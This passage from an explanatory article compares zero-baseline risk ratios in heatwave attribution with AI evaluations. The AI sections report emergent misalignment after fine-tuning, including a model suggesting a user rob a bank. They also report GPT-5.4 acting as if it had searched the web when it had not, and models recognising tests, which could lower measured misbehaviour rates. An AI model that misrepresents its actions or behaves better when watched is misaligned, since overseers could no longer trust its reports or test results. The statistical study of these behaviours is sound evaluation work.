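A third group of critics argues that researchers should report the change in temperature instead of the risk ratio. For the 2021 heatwave, Quilcaille and colleagues estimated that climate change had added 3.1 °C (interval 1.4 to 5.1 °C). The upper end is less than four times the lower end, whereas the risk ratio ranges from 7 to more than 10,000. Philip and colleagues, who defined the event differently, estimated 2.0 °C. The two temperature estimates are therefore much closer to each other than the risk ratios of 150 and 10,000 are.

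Quilcaille and colleagues reply that the wide spread in results for very rare events doesn't reduce confidence that climate change had a strong influence. This is a fair defence of that conclusion, but it doesn't justify the figure of 10,000.

A better reason to keep the ratio is that a temperature change doesn't provide the same information. Knowing that a heatwave was 2 °C hotter isn't enough for a court to determine whether it would have reached a damaging threshold without warming, or for a planner to determine how often to expect it. The temperature estimate also has weaknesses, since it depends on the estimated trend and on separating human influence from natural variability. But it is far more stable than the ratio, so it is the better headline figure when p0 is close to zero.

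### Choosing the wording

The Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, objects that the demand for quick, definitive answers may draw attention away from the uncertainties in attribution studies. The history of the phrase "virtually impossible without climate change" gives this concern some support, but that is a reason to word such claims more precisely, not to stop making them. The table lists suggested wording for different kinds of evidence.

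| Evidence | Wording it supports |
|---|---|
| Infinite best estimate with a low lower bound | "at least *X* times as likely, and too rare without warming for a reliable estimate" |
| No event in *n* counterfactual simulations | "did not occur in *n* simulated years without human influence", with the lower bound |
| Lower bound above 100, supported by observations and several realistic models | "almost certainly would not have happened without climate change" |
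| The same, and an upper limit on p0 below about 1 in 10,000 a year that holds for different plausible tails | "virtually impossible without climate change" |
| Comparison with an earlier year | "virtually impossible in the climate of 1976", if the ratio and p0 meet the same conditions |
| Very uncertain ratio but a well-constrained change in temperature | "about 2 °C hotter because of climate change" |
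| Contribution of a single producer | the warming it added, and how much less likely the event would be without it |

The limit of 1 in 10,000 is a matter of judgement, but some limit on p0 is necessary because a high risk ratio doesn't by itself make an event virtually impossible without climate change. Suppose an event occurs on average once every 2 years today and would occur once every 200 years without warming. The risk ratio is 100 and PN is 0.99, so this year's event almost certainly needed human influence. But even without warming, such an event would have about a 39% chance of occurring at least once in a century.

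## AI behaviours never observed in the baseline model

Researchers who compare AI models can also get a zero in the denominator of the risk ratio. After a change in training or settings, a model may show a behaviour at a measurable rate, while the unchanged model, the baseline, did not show it in any test. The estimated risk ratio p1/p0 is then infinite, where p1 is the rate in the changed model and p0 is the rate in the baseline. The AI studies below do not draw a parallel with climate attribution, but the same statistics apply to their counts, with one model response as a trial instead of one simulated year.

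### Emergent misalignment: 360 responses against none

Fine-tuning means training a finished language model further on a smaller dataset. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code led it to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reproduces the effect and reports that training on bad advice can also cause it. After training on incorrect advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

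Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on harmful medical advice, then gave it 168 prompts on other subjects, eight times each. A second language model scored the responses, and a response counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 70 for coherence. Of the 1,344 responses, 360 (26.8%) met both criteria. A version fine-tuned on harmless medical advice gave no misaligned answers in 112 responses.

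By the rule of three, the rate in the harmless version could still be as high as about 3/112, or 2.7% (2.6% by the exact formula). The exact lower bound on the ratio needs a small adjustment because the two samples differ in size. With *k* events in the changed model and none in the baseline,

lower bound = [*q*/(1 − *q*)] × (baseline trials / changed-model trials), where *q* = 0.05^(1/*k*)

For *k* = 360, the first factor is about 120 and the second is 1/12, so the bound is 10.

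| Changed model | Baseline | 95% upper limit on baseline rate | 95% lower bound on ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 100 (example) | 0 of 100 | 3.0% | 6.2 |
| 360 of 1,344 (Haseeb and Tahir) | 0 of 112 | 2.6% | 10 |
| 360 of 1,344 (hypothetical larger baseline) | 0 of 1,344 | 0.22% | 120 |

(The formula assumes rare events. For common behaviours, it gives a slightly cautious bound.)

A ratio of at least 10 means that at least 90% of the misaligned answers would not have occurred with harmless training. However, Haseeb and Tahir used different prompts for the harmless version and warn that the two rates are not a matched comparison. If those prompts were less likely to provoke a bad answer, the bound is too high.

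Responses to the same prompt are also not independent trials, just as simulated years that share the same ocean conditions are not. If the 112 responses came from 14 prompts, with eight responses each, and each prompt always produced the same kind of answer, there would be only 14 independent trials. The upper limit on the baseline rate would then be 19%, and the lower bound on the ratio would fall to about 1.4. Real responses vary more than this, so the correct lower bound lies between 1.4 and the value calculated by treating all 112 responses as independent.

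### When the bootstrap gives a threshold of zero

*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (November 2026) contains another zero baseline. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues searched for datasets that look ordinary but cause unexpected behaviour in models trained on them. They count a dataset as causing a behaviour only if the fine-tuned model scores above the upper end of a 95% bootstrap interval for the untuned model.

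The untuned Qwen3-1.7B scored zero on two of the eight behaviours, threatening the user and answering as if living in the nineteenth century. The upper end of the bootstrap interval was therefore also zero. The bootstrap fails in the same way for counterfactual climate runs in which the event never occurs. For the nineteenth-century behaviour, the untuned model gave four responses to each of 81 prompts. Zero occurrences in 324 responses is compatible with a rate of up to 0.9%, or up to 3.6% if only the 81 prompts count as independent.

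Ye and colleagues also require at least three responses that show the behaviour, which partly solves the problem. They test each fine-tuned model with one response per prompt. If three of a fine-tuned model's 81 responses show the behaviour and none of the baseline model's 324 do, the lower bound on the risk ratio is 2.3, so three responses are enough to show an effect for a single dataset chosen in advance.

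A few such responses from a tuned model are less convincing when researchers test thousands of datasets. If the untuned model's true rate were 0.5%, there would be about a 20% chance that none of its 324 responses showed the behaviour. About 8 in every 1,000 datasets with no effect would then produce three or more such responses. Anyone who relies on a single dataset that only just passed should test both models again with more responses.

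### Which model is the baseline?

The baseline in an AI comparison can be the original model, a model fine-tuned on harmless data, or a model that never had safety training, and their rates can be very different. Wang and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4o without safety training scored 7% for misalignment before they trained it on bad advice. *Position* (2026), a critique of the evidence in misalignment research, reports that a model fine-tuned on scatological preferences gave 47 misaligned answers in 1,039 coherent responses (4.5%). No rate can exceed 100%, so the risk ratio cannot be higher than about 14 with the GPT-4o baseline or about 22 with the fine-tuned model.

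The right baseline depends on the question. Comparing a fine-tuned model with the original shows the whole effect of fine-tuning, while comparing it with a model trained on harmless answers to the same prompts isolates the effect of the harmful content. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) use both in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They compared eight models before and after fine-tuning on 13 datasets, and also trained models on matched harmless versions of 12 of these datasets. Misalignment rose very little in the models trained on the harmless versions. The definition of success in *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) counts a change only if it is statistically significant and larger than the changes that harmless fine-tuning normally causes.

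Judging errors also affect the measured baseline rate. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, the measured p0 will be about 0.001 even if the true rate is zero, and a changed model with a rate of 26.8% will appear to have a ratio of about 270. A judge that misses mild cases can instead produce a measured rate of zero when the true rate is small but positive. Domingues and colleagues checked their two judges against human labels and found agreement of about 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. At that level, judging errors could easily exceed a baseline rate of 1 in 1,000.

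### Forecasting from small tests to large deployments

A developer may test a model on a few thousand prompts and then release it to users who send billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used extreme value theory to estimate how likely a behaviour is to appear across a larger number of prompts, even if it never occurred in the test.

For each prompt, they measure the elicitation probability *p*, which is the probability that a response to that prompt shows the behaviour. A language model writes text in small units called tokens and calculates a probability for each possible next token. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a particular response, however small, without waiting for it to occur. The forecast then has three steps:

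1. Convert each prompt's probability into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p*.
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of prompts that reach each score.
3. Extend the line to the share of interest, such as 1 in 100,000 prompts.

The straight line corresponds to a Gumbel tail, the type with a shape parameter of zero. It implies that −ln *p* for the most dangerous prompts falls by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. For example, suppose the worst 1 in 100 prompts have a probability of at least one in a million, and the worst 1 in 1,000 have at least one in 10,000. The values of −ln *p* are 13.8 and 9.2, so the factor is 1.5. Dividing 9.2 by 1.5 gives 6.1, and dividing by 1.5 again gives 4.1. These values correspond to forecast probabilities of about 0.2% for the worst 1 in 10,000 prompts and 1.7% for the worst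 1 in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They mostly used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast results for 10,000 to 90,000, so the longest extrapolations covered almost three orders of magnitude. The table gives the average error in powers of ten. The alternative method fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of fitting a line to the highest ones.

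| Forecast | Gumbel tail | Normal distribution of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability for any prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a chosen probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one occurrence (from 1,000 prompts) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of 50, but 86% of the forecasts that used 900 prompts to predict the result for 90,000 were within a factor of ten. The Gumbel method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the normal distribution. The forecasts are useful for estimating how quickly a risk grows, but they are too imprecise to support an exact ratio between two models.

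The Gumbel-tail assumption matters as much here as it does for heat. On this scale, the tail has no upper bound short of certainty, so the method can never show that a behaviour is impossible. The forecasts are too high if the true tail thins out faster than a Gumbel tail, and too low if it thins out more slowly. Jones and colleagues suggest testing other tail types in future work. They also assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Extrapolating from 1,000 prompts to a billion would cover six orders of magnitude, twice as many as they tested.

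### Measuring a baseline rate too small to count

A baseline rate of exactly zero is impossible for most language models. The model gives every token a positive probability, so every possible response has a positive probability too, unless the developer's settings exclude unlikely tokens. Without such settings, a zero count means that the behaviour was too rare to appear in the sample.

Repeated sampling confirms that behaviours never observed in the baseline model are often just rare. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely response, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. After 10,000 randomly sampled responses to each request, 74% had produced at least one harmful answer.

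Angell and colleagues reduce the necessary number of samples with a method called importance sampling. They modify the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from the modified version, and weight each harmful answer by

weight = probability of the answer in the original model / its probability in the modified model

Averaging the weights, with harmless answers counted as zero, gives an estimate of the original model's rate of harmful answers. The weights correct for the oversampling, as similar weights do when climate scientists clone hot simulations. Angell and colleagues could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 with 500 samples, and overall their method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain counting.

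This suggests a way to replace an infinite ratio with an estimate. A fine-tuned model that often shows the behaviour could serve as the modified version. Researchers would take its misaligned answers, calculate how probable each one was in the baseline model, and average the weights to estimate p0. The main danger is that the baseline may misbehave in ways that the fine-tuned model rarely does. The sample would then miss those answers, making the estimate of p0 too low and the ratio too high. Weights for long answers also vary enormously, so a few of them can dominate the average.

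In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) try to control both problems while training the modified model. They tested their method on more than 300 events with known probabilities as low as one in a billion. For one group of events rarer than one in 10 million, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain counting. In the small model GPT-2, 95% of the estimates for such events were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value. The tests used models with at most 2.6 billion parameters, far smaller than leading commercial systems.

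These methods need the probabilities of whole responses, which outsiders often can't get from commercial models. Domingues and colleagues found that several recent OpenAI models return at most five token probabilities at a time and that GPT-6 Astra returns none.

### How AI baselines differ from climate baselines

Researchers can rerun the baseline AI system itself, whereas they can only simulate the counterfactual climate. They also know exactly what they changed in the AI system. A large risk ratio is easier to show when the behaviour is common after the change. With p1 at 26.8%, about 1,700 baseline responses without the behaviour would be enough to show a ratio of at least 150. Showing the same for a 1,000-year heatwave would take about 450,000 simulated years without one.

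A heatwave has a temperature, so a summer that came within a degree of the record contains information about the tail. Many AI behaviours have no such scale, which makes their tails harder to estimate. Yang and colleagues give the example of an AI agent whose actions delete important data. The agent either deletes the data or doesn't, and it is not obvious which harmless runs came close. The elicitation probability supplies a scale, but it measures how likely a prompt is to cause the behaviour, not how severe the behaviour is. AI behaviours also have no equivalent of the physical limit that rising air places on temperature, so nothing outside the data helps to determine the tail.

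The rate also depends on the prompts. Angell and colleagues asked another model to reword their requests without changing the meaning. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19%. An upper limit that is valid for one set of prompts can therefore be wrong for another. Suppose a baseline model misbehaves in 1 of 1,000 responses to a certain kind of prompt, and such prompts make up 0.1% of a test. The behaviour will probably not occur in 100,000 trials, in which case the upper limit will be 3 in 100,000. If these prompts make up 5% of real use, the rate there will be 5 in 100,000, above the limit.

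In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) define an artificial distribution of prompts and estimate tail probabilities for that distribution only. Their results changed substantially when they changed the distribution, and they warn against reading the probabilities as rates in real use.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tested a new model under conditions closer to real use by having it write the next response in conversations with an earlier model. Their forecasts were mostly within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. But they predicted that GPT-5.4 would use a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses, and they later measured 35.2. They attribute most of this error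 to differences between the simulation and the real service, which a larger sample would not have corrected.

A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, a problem with no counterpart in climate science. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real conversations. It labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. This shows that the model can recognise tests, but not whether it behaves better in them. If a baseline model does behave better in tests, its measured rate is too low, and repeating the same test makes the estimate more precise without correcting the bias. Williams and colleagues also found that simulated conversations were about as hard to recognise as real ones, which makes them a better basis for a baseline rate than conventional tests.

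### Reporting a behaviour never seen in the baseline

"Never seen in the baseline" has little meaning without the size and nature of the test. A report should state:

- the number of baseline trials, including how many different prompts they used and how many responses per prompt
- where the prompts came from, and whether both models received the same ones
- the upper limit on the baseline rate, with its confidence level
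- the lower bound on the risk ratio.

It should also describe the baseline model and how the judge defined the behaviour. Williams and colleagues add one half to each count to keep their ratios finite. This is reasonable for scoring forecasts, but it does not replace the lower bound.

Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. They set a good example by stating in advance that finding none would mean no new kind occurred in more than about 0.003% of responses. This limit is higher than the 0.0004% given by the rule of three because they assumed that reviewers would reliably notice a behaviour only if it occurred at least ten times, and because they allowed for up to ten different kinds.

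For the harmful medical training, a suitable statement would be: "The harmful version gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time. The harmless version gave none in 112 responses to a different set of prompts, so its rate on those prompts was probably below 2.6%. If the two sets of prompts are comparable and the responses are independent, the harmful version's rate was probably at least 10 times as high."
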